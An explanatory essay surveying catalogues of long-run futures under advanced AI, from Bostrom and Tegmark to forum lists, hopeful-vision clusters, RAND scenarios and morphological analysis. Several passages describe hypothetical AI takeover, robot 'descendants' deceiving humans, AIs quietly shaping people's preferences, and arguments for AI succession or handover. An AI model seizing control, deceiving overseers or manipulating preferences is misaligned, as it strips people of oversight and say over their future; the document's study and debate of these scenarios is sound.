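# Mapping possible long-run futures when advanced AI could bring about almost any of them

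## What does it mean to say that AI could make almost any future achievable?

Mapping long-run futures means surveying and sorting the courses that human civilization could take over the coming centuries and beyond, so that people can compare them. For most of history the subject belonged to theology. Kant, Hegel and Marx took it up later, as did science fiction, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) complained in *The Future of Humanity* that people still rarely treated it as a topic on which to have factually correct beliefs. Interest has grown with the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. If people build such AI and keep control of it, it may remove most of the technical limits on what a civilization can do. Scarcity, disease and distance have so far ruled out most of the worlds people might have wanted to live in, and without those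 limits the hard question would be which world to bring about.

People use "the future" to mean several different things. For a family whose restaurant lease expires in two years, a possible future is a complete course of the world from now on, down to every meal the restaurant serves, in more detail than anyone could write out. A scenario is a partial description, such as "The restaurant moves across town and the daughter takes it over." It fits an enormous number of possible futures, including some in which the daughter sells the restaurant within a year. An option is something the family can do now or soon that changes which futures are likely or still reachable, such as renewing the lease this month. If the family sorts the possible futures by where the restaurant is and who runs it, they have a small space of futures to consider.

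The same distinction holds for a whole civilization. Bostrom notes that the future of humanity, strictly speaking, includes what you will have for breakfast next Thursday, and that it becomes a topic only when people leave out nearly all of that detail. They keep a few features that matter on almost any view, such as whether life that began on Earth dies out, whether it spreads through the galaxy, and whether machine intelligence overtakes biological intelligence. So when writers on this subject describe "a future", they are nearly always describing a scenario.

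### From the completion conjecture to the plastic world

The idea that almost any future could become achievable starts from Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. He proposed that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. The reasoning is that neglect only delays a capability, because either researchers reach it by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding makes the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". On this view, funding decisions affect the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually do.

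Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with physical law but so difficult that even endless effort would never produce it. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even as other research continues, because of a permanent and well-enforced ban, for example. Even if the conjecture is true, its condition that research continues may not be met, since a civilization could destroy itself or abandon research before it has developed every possible technology.

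Bostrom points to a method for identifying what is achievable, which the engineer Eric Drexler named theoretical applied science. It uses established physical laws and computer simulation to work out how systems that nobody can yet build would behave. The method does not settle every case, but it can show that some capabilities now out of reach are feasible in principle, without forecasting when they will arrive.

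The conjecture concerns capabilities, which people may use in many different ways or not at all. What they do with a capability depends on the order in which technologies arrive, law and culture, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance. Two civilizations could therefore end up with identical tools and live in entirely different worlds. The conjecture is easily misread as a claim that history has only one destination.

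In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom called the end point "technological maturity", the attainment of capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asked what life would be like there. Many older utopias promise that nobody goes hungry or that nobody has to work. Bostrom also considers a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose because machines do almost everything better. Cuthbertson reports in *AI and the meaning of life* that a further stage is the "plastic" utopia, where people can configure anything as they like, including their own bodies and mental states. In an earlier interview with The Creative Process, Bostrom had described human nature as "plastic in the sense of malleable". In a *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott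 Alexander imagines people who change their material conditions as easily as their desktop wallpaper, and who can whisper to a cloud of tiny robots to order a five-hundred-storey palace.

None of this strictly requires AI. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom grants that people could in principle get most of the same capabilities by writing a separate program for every task in the economy. He thinks it would be far easier to build one AI that can learn all the tasks. AI therefore mostly adds speed. The completion conjecture sets no date and would be true even if maturity took a million years. The philosopher William MacAskill, interviewed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, takes seriously the possibility that AI will drive at least a century's worth of technological development in a decade, and possibly much more. If that happens, the far end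 of the list becomes a concern for people now alive.

### What a future has to pass

A future is achievable if it is physically possible and some actor or group of actors could get there from the present. Anyone who wants to steer towards it also needs a description good enough to tell it apart from similar ones. Many futures meet some of these conditions but not others.

Superintelligence could tell us more about what physics permits, but it could not change those limits. For example, no amount of engineering will let members of a civilization spread across many stars talk to one another without delay, as they often do in novels, because no signal travels faster than light.

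A world in which every nuclear-armed state dismantles its weapons within the next year is easy to describe, and the engineering is familiar. But no government or coalition can bring it about, because it depends on how others act. Giving everyone more capability would not obviously help with that.

Most of the serious doubts about the premise concern whether civilization can reach such futures. Bostrom raises some of these doubts himself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he considers the possibility that civilization almost certainly gets devastated at some level of technology, for instance because biological tools let anybody with basic training kill millions. A flourishing mature civilization could then be physically possible even though the ordinary path to it runs through a stage that few civilizations survive. *Deep Utopia* deliberately sets all such obstacles aside. Bostrom told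 Clearer Thinking that the book leaves out the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people want), the governance problem (keeping people from using them for war and oppression) and the question of how to treat digital minds, so that it can ask what comes afterwards. The book therefore describes life after these problems are solved and doesn't argue that anyone will solve them.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, finds it "quite unlikely" that creatures like us would long remain rich, at peace and in full control of a world that contains far more capable beings, though he doesn't argue for this judgement there. MacAskill, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, explains more of the mechanism behind his worry. He imagines the technological history of 1925 to 2025 taking ten years, while people went on thinking and deciding at their usual pace. The Manhattan Project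 would have started only three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real thirteen-day crisis, thought that a much shorter one would probably have led to more aggressive decisions. Faster technology can therefore prevent futures that depend on people having time to think.

Whether a future is achievable also depends on who is trying to achieve it. A world that acts as one may be able to reach a future that a world of rivals could not, even if each rival would prefer that future to what they have. Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world coordinated at the highest level. He suggests to Clearer Thinking that the AI transition could produce one, either because a single actor gains enough power to impose itself or because new technology makes agreements easier to reach. In the first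 case, that actor could achieve more, but everyone else could achieve drastically less.

A civilization might have every means of building the world it would most want and still be unable to say which world that is. Single improvements are easy to describe, and a world just like ours but without childhood leukaemia is plainly better. But Bostrom observes that when people keep adding such improvements, they eventually reach a world that no longer attracts them, and that it is hard to conceive of a utopia that would greatly attract even oneself. MacAskill, asked to picture a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings, says that as a moral philosopher he has "no clue".

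### What remains scarce at maturity

Even a civilization that had overcome every obstacle could not have everything, because its energy and space would still be finite. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines descendants who exploit 99.99% of the energy in a region that expands at 99.99% of the speed of light, and points out that their supply is still limited. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000 of such an expansion, the volume within reach would grow about a thousandfold, because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius. A population that doubled every hundred years would double ninety times over the same period, growing by a factor of roughly 10^27. Any sustained exponential growth would eventually outpace the growth in volume, however good the technology.

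Other goods, which economists call positional goods, are scarce because their value depends on rank. In an example Bostrom gives to Clearer Thinking, two billionaires each want the biggest yacht in the world. They can keep building longer yachts, but no amount of economic growth lets both of them have the biggest. Bostrom thinks positional goods already help to explain why people did not stop working as they grew richer. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that his successors would be four to eight times as rich and would scarcely need to work. By Bostrom's rough estimate, people now work perhaps 25% less, and much of the extra wealth has gone into keeping up with the neighbours. Because positional goods stay scarce however rich people become, even a world that is "solved" in his sense would leave some preferences unsatisfied.

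Control over other people is a related case. If I want you to admire me or live by my religion, whether I get what I want depends on you, unless I am a despot. A world that might be entirely plastic for one ruler cannot be plastic in the same way for everyone who lives in it.

Some futures are achievable individually but not together. In Schwitzgebel's deliberately silly example, one group wants to turn a mountain into candy, while ten thousand other superintelligences have different plans for the same mountain. Each plan is technologically possible, but at most one will happen unless the parties find a compromise that none of them started with.

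Schwitzgebel believes that Bostrom discusses such limits but underrates them, and gives an evolutionary reason. Selection needs only heritable traits and differences in how fast their bearers reproduce. The first AI system that can copy itself and keep its descendants to a stable design begins a lineage. If births outpace deaths, that lineage grows exponentially, and even beings with no interest in reproducing must compete with it for resources. He does not predict that the competition will be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He guesses that futures without such competition are unstable, because a single fast-reproducing lineage is enough to restart it.

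That last step is the weakest. A singleton, or a binding agreement with good enough enforcement, could stop the first such lineage before it grew, and a mature civilization might be unusually good at enforcement. Schwitzgebel's post does not discuss this possibility. But the world would then stay plastic only because some authority held the lineages back, and doing so would itself settle one of the largest questions about the future.

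"Almost any future" is therefore too strong if taken literally. A more defensible claim is that advanced AI could make a very large share of physically possible futures achievable for those who can act together or impose their will on the rest.

### AI at the end of 2026

By late 2026 AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Software is also where one would expect AI to advance first. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects very fast progress in fields where researchers can work from the armchair, such as mathematics and computer science, and delays where they must run physical experiments, build equipment or satisfy regulators. AI might invent hundreds of new drugs, but each would still have to go through human trials. An ideal trial of how diet early in life affects life expectancy would take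 seventy years, however capable its designers. The progress in software supports the premise that AI could be capable enough to bring about almost any future, at least for work that needs no laboratory. It doesn't show that rival states and companies could agree on which future to pursue, or that anyone could describe that future. The premise also assumes that people would keep control of far more capable systems, and progress in software doesn't show that either.

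### Why anyone would want a map

People can get by with a short list of aims while their capabilities limit what they can achieve. A medieval peasant who dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where there was always enough to eat, did not have to compare it with many alternatives. Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, quotes Bostrom's view that civilization is approaching a critical juncture, with consequential choices "about what kind of future we want". In the podcast, Bostrom adds that someone, perhaps in an AI lab or a government, will have to decide, and that he would hate to see them settle on the first idea that came to mind. Hammerton thinks preparing for this choice is an excellent motive for the book, but regrets that the book never returns to it or shows in any detail how its discussions would help. The complaint is fair, and it applies to any survey of possible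 futures that doesn't help people choose among them.

In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill observes that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost no one has set out a positive vision of what should follow. He proposes aiming for an intermediate state, which he calls viatopia, from which society could find its way to a near-best future. Aiming for viatopia still requires some idea of what could come after it, if only to know which options to keep open.

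In *AI Prospects* (2025), Drexler holds that our options are narrower than they seem, because competition constrains what anyone can do in the near term, and also broader, because AI will change what is achievable. He surveys the choices because people's existing goals, which made sense under the old limits, may then be obsolete. For example, a state might plan for military advantage because it assumes that its rivals' promises are impossible to check. It might plan differently if AI could produce provably secure software at scale and so make verification practical. It is uncertain whether this option will materialise, but a government that has never heard of it will not weigh it against an arms race.

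## Which long-run futures have people described so far?

Several people have catalogued the futures that advanced AI might lead to. The shortest catalogue has five main entries and the longest has more than seventy. Each entry is a scenario that covers many possible futures, and the catalogues differ mostly in how they sort the scenarios. Most of the scenarios involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do.

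### Two lists and a chart

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark begins by asking readers seven questions about the future they want. Should superintelligence exist? Should humans stay as they are, merge with machines, move into computers or be replaced? Should humans or machines be in control? Should AIs be conscious? Should a civilization maximise good experiences, minimise suffering, or aim for neither? Should life spread into space? Should future beings have a purpose we would find worthwhile, or is it enough that they seem content? He then describes twelve outcomes, chosen to span the range of possibilities for the next ten thousand years.

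| What happens | Outcome | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans and superintelligence coexist | Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds copied into software) and superintelligences live side by side under strict property rights |
| | Benevolent dictator | One AI openly runs society for people's happiness and enforces strict rules |
| | Protector god | An AI looks after people but hides so well that many doubt it exists |
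| | Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals |
| | Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use the technology it produces |
| Something stops the development of superintelligence | Gatekeeper | One superintelligence exists only to prevent anyone from creating another |
| | 1984 | A worldwide surveillance state bans the research |
| | Reversion | Humanity forgets modern technology and goes back to simple farming |
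| | Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property, guarantee everyone an income and have little reason to build superintelligence |
| Humans die out | Conquerors | AIs kill everyone |
| | Descendants | AIs gently replace people, who come to think of them as their children |
| | Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out before anyone builds superintelligence |

Tegmark tells most of these as stories and then raises objections to them. In the benevolent dictatorship, for example, the AI has divided Earth into sectors for things such as learning, art, parties, wildlife and various religions. People can move between sectors. Each sector has its own rules in addition to a few universal ones, such as a ban on harming anyone. Poverty and disease are gone. But everyone wears a bracelet that can sedate or execute them, the AI limits how many children people have, and scientists can't discover anything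 the AI doesn't already know.

When Tegmark asked friends and colleagues which of the twelve scenarios they preferred, he found no consensus, and people who liked a scenario usually disliked some part of it. He also asked the public in an online *Superintelligence survey* (2017), which 14,866 people had answered when he published the results. The list works well for learning what people prefer, because it gives them something specific to react to, but it is less useful for finding out what is possible. Seven questions with only two answers each would allow 128 combinations, and though many make no sense, twelve stories can cover only a few of the rest. Tegmark calls the list incomplete.

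*60+ Possible Futures*, a list on an internet forum, is meant to cover a wider range. Its author asked readers to suggest missing scenarios and promised to add any that the author thought at least 0.01% likely and that did not largely repeat an existing entry. The list has grown to 73 scenarios in eight categories. In four categories, AGI does not arrive: people prevent it, they go extinct from another cause first, civilization takes a different path, or something stranger intervenes, such as aliens who melt every computer. In the other four, AGI arrives and either everyone dies, people survive and life stays fairly normal, people survive but become very different, or AI reshapes the universe to suit some set of values.

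A 0.01% chance is roughly the chance of tossing thirteen heads in a row. If every entry only just met that threshold, all 73 together would account for less than 1% of the probability, so a long list does not necessarily cover most of what could happen. The list also mixes routes with outcomes. In three entries, a single drastic act makes AGI permanently impossible, and they differ only in whether ordinary humans, enhanced humans or a narrow AI carries it out. "Human retirement", in which AI does all the work and everyone gets a fair share of the goods, describes an outcome but not how it would come about. One commenter expected the real future to be a mixture of many entries, with some people enhanced, some left behind, some simulated and some "lazy in paradise".

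*How It Could Go*, an interactive chart by the organisation Globaia, places 26 ways in which humans and AI might coexist on two axes instead of sorting them into categories. Readers can also add eight routes to an AI takeover. The horizontal axis measures how much control people keep, and the vertical axis measures how well they fare. The chart makes it easy to see that these are separate questions, since people could live very well and have no say in anything. Globaia concludes that most scenarios involve surrendering control. That may be true of the scenarios on the chart, but it depends on which ones people thought of and chose to plot, and adding more versions of the same takeover story wouldn't make a takeover more likely.

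### Five kinds of hopeful future

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers only futures that somebody has proposed as good. Its author thinks that people agree more easily about what counts as disaster than flourishing, and that avoiding disaster still leaves a vast range of futures to choose from. The survey groups the proposals into five clusters.

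In the "Abundance Aligns Incentives" cluster, AI makes everyone so rich that fighting over shares is no longer worth the risk. AI agents also make bargaining easy by finding partners, checking facts, negotiating and enforcing agreements on people's behalf. Defence has to be easier than attack, since otherwise people could gain by robbing those who cooperate. The cluster rests on the assumptions that nobody gains overwhelming power before the bargaining systems exist, that people care about how much they have rather than whether they have more than others, and that each extra unit of wealth matters less to them than the one before.

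To see why that last assumption matters, suppose two states each want about 1,000 units of resources and have little use for more. If each has 100, winning a war for all 200 brings a state closer to what it wants. If growth gives each 1,000, the winner gains almost nothing it values and the loser loses everything, so neither has much reason to fight. But suppose one state values every additional unit equally and has a 60% chance of winning. Before the growth, war gives it 120 units on average instead of 100, and afterwards 1,200 instead of 1,000. Unless the war itself destroys a lot, growth doesn't make that state more peaceful. Wealth also doesn't help when two groups want something that can't be divided, such as a holy site. The usual answer is a lottery, but the survey finds that proposals don't make clear how anyone would set one up or enforce the result.

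Liberal pluralist visions start from the principle that nobody, however wise, may impose a way of life on others. The right to leave any community protects people from being trapped in somebody else's utopia. This assumes that they have somewhere to go, that everyone accepts the basic rules, and that people can still leave when a far more capable being wants them to stay. Somebody has to enforce the right against the strongest actors, and nobody can be free to leave that enforcer's jurisdiction. Classical liberalism gives this job to the state, but no state has ever had to restrain a superintelligence. The survey also raises the possibility that someone could design digital minds never to want to leave, however badly their lives were going.

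The waypoint cluster contains proposals such as viatopia and the "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible. These proposals depend on the assumption that what people learn by waiting is worth more than what is lost through the delay. They also depend on the institutions that keep choices open not producing lock-in themselves, where lock-in is a state of affairs that stays extremely hard to change for a very long time.

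In a cosmic bargain, people who can no longer expect to control superintelligent AI accept a limited share of the universe and leave the rest to the AIs. The share has to be enough for people to live well, the agreement has to last over cosmic timescales, and, above all, the AIs need a reason to agree. People might have leverage while they still decide whether to release a system, or the AIs might want a reputation for keeping promises because they expect to deal with other powerful beings later. According to the survey, people can't trust an AI's promise if they can't read its mind, but if they could read it well enough to trust it, they could probably have built an AI that shared their values and needed no bargain. A much more intelligent AI might also dictate terms that people could only accept or refuse.

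Under preference extrapolation, AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. In the centralised version, best known from Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", one process looks for wishes that humanity as a whole would share. In the decentralised version, everyone has a personal AI that works out their considered wishes, and the AIs bargain with one another where those wishes conflict. Both versions assume that AI can extrapolate people's preferences without distorting them, though it would be hard to distinguish an AI that represents your preferences from one that quietly shapes them. The decentralised version also cannot catch a moral mistake that everyone makes, because it only improves each person's own views.

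*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes the clusters as combinable ingredients because they play different roles. The abundance proposals explain why actors might cooperate, while the pluralist ones are about which rules they should live by, so a single world could have both. Humanity might also spend a century at a waypoint, then make a cosmic bargain and govern its share on pluralist lines. Some combinations are harder. Centralised extrapolation, for example, gives one AI the authority that pluralists think no one should have, though that AI might conclude that most people want a pluralist world.

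Even if the clusters combine this easily, people still defend different ones. The author thinks this is often because they disagree about facts or about the nature of morality. Somebody who thinks that attack will be much easier than defence, or who mainly fears that individuals will misuse AI, will tolerate more concentrated power. Somebody who mainly fears lock-in will want power spread out, even if that means some disorder. Centralised extrapolation looks better to people who believe that a good enough reasoner could discover moral truths. This explanation is persuasive, but it is the author's own impression of the literature. Nobody has tested it by asking people for their views on these questions and then seeing which visions they choose.

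Some visions fit none of the clusters well. The philosopher David Pearce wants to redesign the biology of pain so that future minds feel only different degrees of wellbeing. Some people want humans to live longer, healthier lives but stay recognisably human, while others want humans to merge with AI until there is no boundary between them. Still others want to build AI only as tools that help people think, and never as agents that act for them, because they consider making one's own decisions part of a good life.

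### One future, sorted three ways

Each kind of catalogue presents the benevolent dictatorship quite differently. Tegmark's list gives it a name and a story, which makes it easy to discuss, but the story combines features that could exist separately. For example, a federation of human governments could offer the same sectors without an AI ruler. A reader who rejects the whole scenario because of the bracelets may never consider that possibility.

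On Globaia's axes, this future would go where people fare well but have little control. The protector god would go nearby, because an AI really runs things there too. But everybody in this future knows the AI is in charge, while many people under the protector god doubt that it exists. The two axes don't show this difference, which many would consider important. They also don't show whether people may have as many children as they like, or whether the AI is conscious and has a life of its own that could go well or badly.

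In terms of the five clusters, the dictatorship combines an AI that works out what people want and provides it, which is close to centralised extrapolation, with free movement between sectors, which is a pluralist right to leave. The central conflict is that residents can leave any sector except the prison sector, but they can't leave the AI's rule. The clusters don't show what daily life would be like, because the survey covers only structure by design. It also covers only hopeful visions, so it leaves out a dictatorship whose AI has misunderstood what people want, even though that world might look much the same for its first hundred years.

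### Futures in which AI replaces humanity

People disagree about whether some futures are hopeful. In the view that critics call successionism, AIs should eventually take humanity's place. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* (1988) Tegmark quotes, imagined that AIs would go off to seek their own fortunes like grown-up children while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical article, quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and should not be resisted. A small movement has formed around the idea. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a 2026 Vox article, attendees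 believed that AIs could become our moral superiors.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Robin Hanson argues on evolutionary grounds that AIs are literally our descendants, and ones especially worth indulging. He observes that evolved creatures indulge their descendants, even very different ones, but are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a thing's descendants are later things that it causes and that resemble it, including in their tendency to produce more like themselves. The resemblance can be passed on through genes or culture, and AIs already inherit a great deal of human culture. But this definition also covers novels, computer viruses and pebbles that a kicked pebble sets moving, so being a descendant can't be enough of a reason for anyone to care about something. Hanson therefore adds conditions, such as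 how much the descendant inherits and how far its line could spread. A commenter replies that people care about particular people they know and about humanity, but rarely about descendants as such.

*Why I am not a successionist* rejects replacement even by an AI that is morally better than we are. The post compares our evolution from apes with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The apes' line continues through us, whereas the chimpanzees' line ends. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain why successionism appeals to people. It suggests that stories about human cruelty and irrationality make the loss of humanity seem less tragic, and so relieve an inner conflict about taking that risk. That may well be true of some believers, but a comforting idea can still be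 correct, so Hanson's argument needs a separate answer.

Replacing humans with AIs is different from letting AIs govern them, and confusing the two muddles the argument. *Against Against Handover* uses "handoverism" for the view that aligned AIs should hold positions of power because that is best for people. The post condemns true successionism, in which AIs kill people or override their interests, but finds handover plausible. Would-be tyrants today need the cooperation of workers and soldiers, a check that disappears once machines do both jobs. This dispute reached the AI companies in late 2026. *Being Against Handoverism* reports that the researcher Jan Leike denied there was a silent consensus in favour of handover, and that Boaz Barak argued people should use AI monitoring to stay in control. The post finds every alternative either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent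 AI in the first place.

The catalogues differ on how to classify futures in which AI replaces humans. Tegmark counts Descendants as a form of human extinction. He adds that over the billions of years ahead it differs from Conquerors only in how the last humans are treated and what they believe, and that the charming robot children might be deceiving them about what comes next. *60+ Possible Futures* has almost the same scenario, "Descendant AI", but lists it among the futures in which "we survive", as very different humans. Whether humanity survives in this future depends on who counts as "we", and neither list settles that. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* leaves out successionist visions, on the grounds that whether they are positive is one of the most contested questions in the field and would need a separate post. That is reasonable for a survey of hopeful visions, but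 someone who reads only this survey will miss a future that some prominent computer scientists want.

### Thinly described regions

Most hopeful visions describe a settled world and say little about how to get there. The 2026 survey's author considers this a serious omission, because the decisions people can influence come during the transition. AI will be advancing quickly then, systems for making and enforcing agreements will be incomplete, and nobody will yet know who ends up with power. Even the promise of abundance could make this period more dangerous, because people who expect enormous wealth in ten years and think that early positions will last have a reason to grab what they can now.

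Other writers do describe the path. The think tank CFG has published AI scenarios with year-by-year storylines and several possible endings, and points out the key decisions for policymakers. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* describes how a promising course could fail, either because a small group seizes the power to steer or because competition wears away every value that doesn't help someone compete. Beyond this, the survey recommends work that starts from one hopeful vision and sets out which people and institutions could bring it about, and in what order.

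Religious and non-Western visions are even rarer, although the subject belonged to theology for most of its history. By its own account, the survey draws its visions almost entirely from analytic philosophy and from people who write about AI safety, effective altruism and rationality. The other catalogues do little better. *60+ Possible Futures* includes "Pious AI", in which an AI adopts a major religion and devotes vast amounts of thought to theology and prayer. The commenter who suggested it said the forum underrated faith as a human value, but also presented this future as what might happen if an attempt to work out humanity's values failed. In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, religions get their own sectors. In both cases an outsider has decided where religion fits, without considering what a believer would hope for from a world without scarcity or whether a believer would want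 such a world.

The catalogues also contain little about worlds with many digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. According to the 2026 survey, AIs appear in most visions as tools, threats or infrastructure, not as beings whose lives might go well or badly. Tegmark does ask, though, whether it would be right to enslave a conscious superintelligence, and considers building only unconscious ones.

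For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 people how likely digital minds are and what would follow. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds; 18 experts on AI research and policy; 7 professional forecasters; 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics; and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. In February and March 2025 they gave probabilities and explained their reasons. They counted only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for wellbeing and suffering, so that large numbers of very simple minds would not distort the answers.

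The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will create them at some point. The median estimates for when this will happen were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Many participants lowered their estimates because a catastrophe might come first, so their estimates for a world that avoids catastrophe would presumably be higher. For some questions, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040. On that assumption, the median participant expected digital minds to have, within five years of the first one's arrival, as much total capacity for wellbeing as a billion humans. Participants disagreed about whether these minds' lives would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good. They expected the public to underestimate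 how much digital minds can feel, and to support basic protection from harm more readily than full civil rights.

These figures depend heavily on who answered. The median probability of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among the digital minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few for a firm conclusion, but they make predictions professionally. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. But they point to a larger survey in which AI researchers and members of the US public also expected the chance of AI with subjective experience to reach 50% by 2050.

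Even the forecasters' 15% would be enough to create problems for the existing catalogues. If digital minds came to outnumber people, Globaia's measure of how well humans fare would leave out most of the population. "Democratic AI", one of the more appealing entries in *60+ Possible Futures*, gives every human one vote on what the AI does but gives digital minds none. If digital minds could vote too, anyone able to make enough copies of one mind to outnumber the other voters could win every election.

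## How can possible futures be laid out systematically?

Tegmark's twelve outcomes and the 73 entries in *60+ Possible Futures* are the ones their makers and readers happened to think of. A more systematic method is to choose features of the future that matter, list the values each could take, and work out what every combination would be like. Some combinations turn out to be worlds that nobody had thought to describe.

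### Two axes, four scenarios

The simplest way to lay out possible futures uses two features. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A small group of experts meets, lists the forces that could shape the future, picks the two it finds most uncertain, and combines two possible outcomes of each to get four scenarios.

They illustrate the method with a simplified version of an exercise that planners at Shell ran in 1972, a year before the oil embargo. The two features are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. If there is a war and the cartel is united, the cartel may embargo a country that arms the other side. If the cartel splits and the region stays at peace, economic growth continues. Shell more or less assumed at the time that the cartel would stay united and the region peaceful. The fourth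 combination is a war with a divided cartel. When the real embargo came, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption of supply, and the method became well known.

Four scenarios are easy to remember and tell apart, but every other feature of the world gets little attention. The experts who pick the two axes may also share the assumptions that the exercise ought to challenge.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND Corporation report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight scenarios using two axes. The first axis is how centralised AGI development is, with two values. The second is which states gain power as a result, with four values.

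| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues revised these scenarios after interviewing 26 people, most of them AI experts. They looked for the outcomes with the largest effects, not the most likely ones, and they don't claim the eight scenarios cover every possibility. They also say the axes are "not fully independent". For example, if training AI becomes cheap, more actors will develop it, and it will be harder for the United States to dominate. Some of the eight boxes are therefore much easier to reach than others, which the table doesn't show.

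The outcome axis measures the power of the United States and its adversaries compared with what they had before. Cold War 2 counts as a gain for adversaries because the United States, though still roughly equal to China, has lost its clear lead. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of everyone else. They gave it no row because such gains tend to favour one side, although it might be the most important outcome to a reader in Brazil or Kenya.

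Other features appear only inside the stories, where Pavel and colleagues thought they mattered. These include how citizens fare, how governments and companies divide the work of building AGI, whether the technology helps authoritarian states more than liberal ones, and how much states want global rules. Two worlds in the same box can therefore differ widely. For example, the wealth from AGI might reach everybody in one version of The New '90s, while a few owners might keep nearly all of it in another.

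### Working with more than two features

Morphological analysis is a way to handle five, ten or more features at once. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the mid-twentieth century, and Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society has since written much of the guidance on doing it with computers. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) traces the idea of systematically combining simple concepts back to Leibniz.

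A group begins by naming the features of its problem and listing the values each can take. In the main example in Ritchey (2015), *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Sweden's rescue services wanted to know how well prepared they were for accidents with hazardous materials. The group chose five features, including the level of planning, staff training and available equipment. Four had four values each, and one had three.

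A configuration takes one value from each feature. To count the configurations, multiply the numbers of values:

configurations = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Here vᵢ is the number of values of feature i, and n is the number of features. The rescue services had 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 768 configurations, far more than a group could sensibly discuss. So the group looked at two values at a time and decided whether they could exist together, a step Ritchey calls the cross-consistency assessment. For example, the group decided that a rescue service could not have a full preparedness plan if its staff had only basic education, which removed every configuration that contained both values.

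The number of pairs to check is the sum, over every pair of features, of the product of their numbers of values:

pairs = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ for every two features i and j, counting each two once

In the Swedish case, six pairs of features have four values on each side, which makes 6 × 16 = 96 pairs of values. The other four pairs each include the feature with three values, which adds 4 × 12 = 48, for a total of 144.

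The method is practical because the number of pairs of values to check grows much more slowly than the number of configurations. With four values per feature, going from five features to nine raises the number of configurations from 1,024 to 262,144, but the number of pairs rises only from 160 to 576. Ritchey finds that the check typically removes 90% or even 99% of the configurations. The group can then fix one or two values and see which others are still possible, or test a strategy against all the remaining configurations.

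Zwicky worked by hand and marked each pair as either possible or impossible. Since the 1990s, software has allowed finer judgements, and Ritchey normally grades each pair as a good fit, possible but doubtful, or impossible. He warns against using many more than three grades, because people seldom know enough about such problems to justify finer distinctions.

The discussion is also useful because people from different professions often use the same word for different things, and they may not notice until they have to decide whether it fits with something else. Ritchey calls the check a "garbage detector" because the first attempt usually shows that some features are too vague or too coarse, and the group has to redefine them.

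### Reasons for ruling out a pair

Ritchey distinguishes logical, empirical and normative reasons for ruling out a combination of options. A logical contradiction follows from the meanings of the words, so people can recognize it without knowing the subject. For example, in a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, the policy of building only in the largest cities contradicted the policy of giving everyone in the country shelter of the same quality.

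Empirical reasons for ruling out a combination depend on what people know about the world. In a Japanese study of disasters, the group crossed types of hazard with ways of reducing risk and ruled out preventing earthquakes. Ritchey adds that earthquakes cannot be prevented "yet". That qualification matters for long-run futures, because there only combinations that break the laws of physics can safely be excluded on technical grounds.

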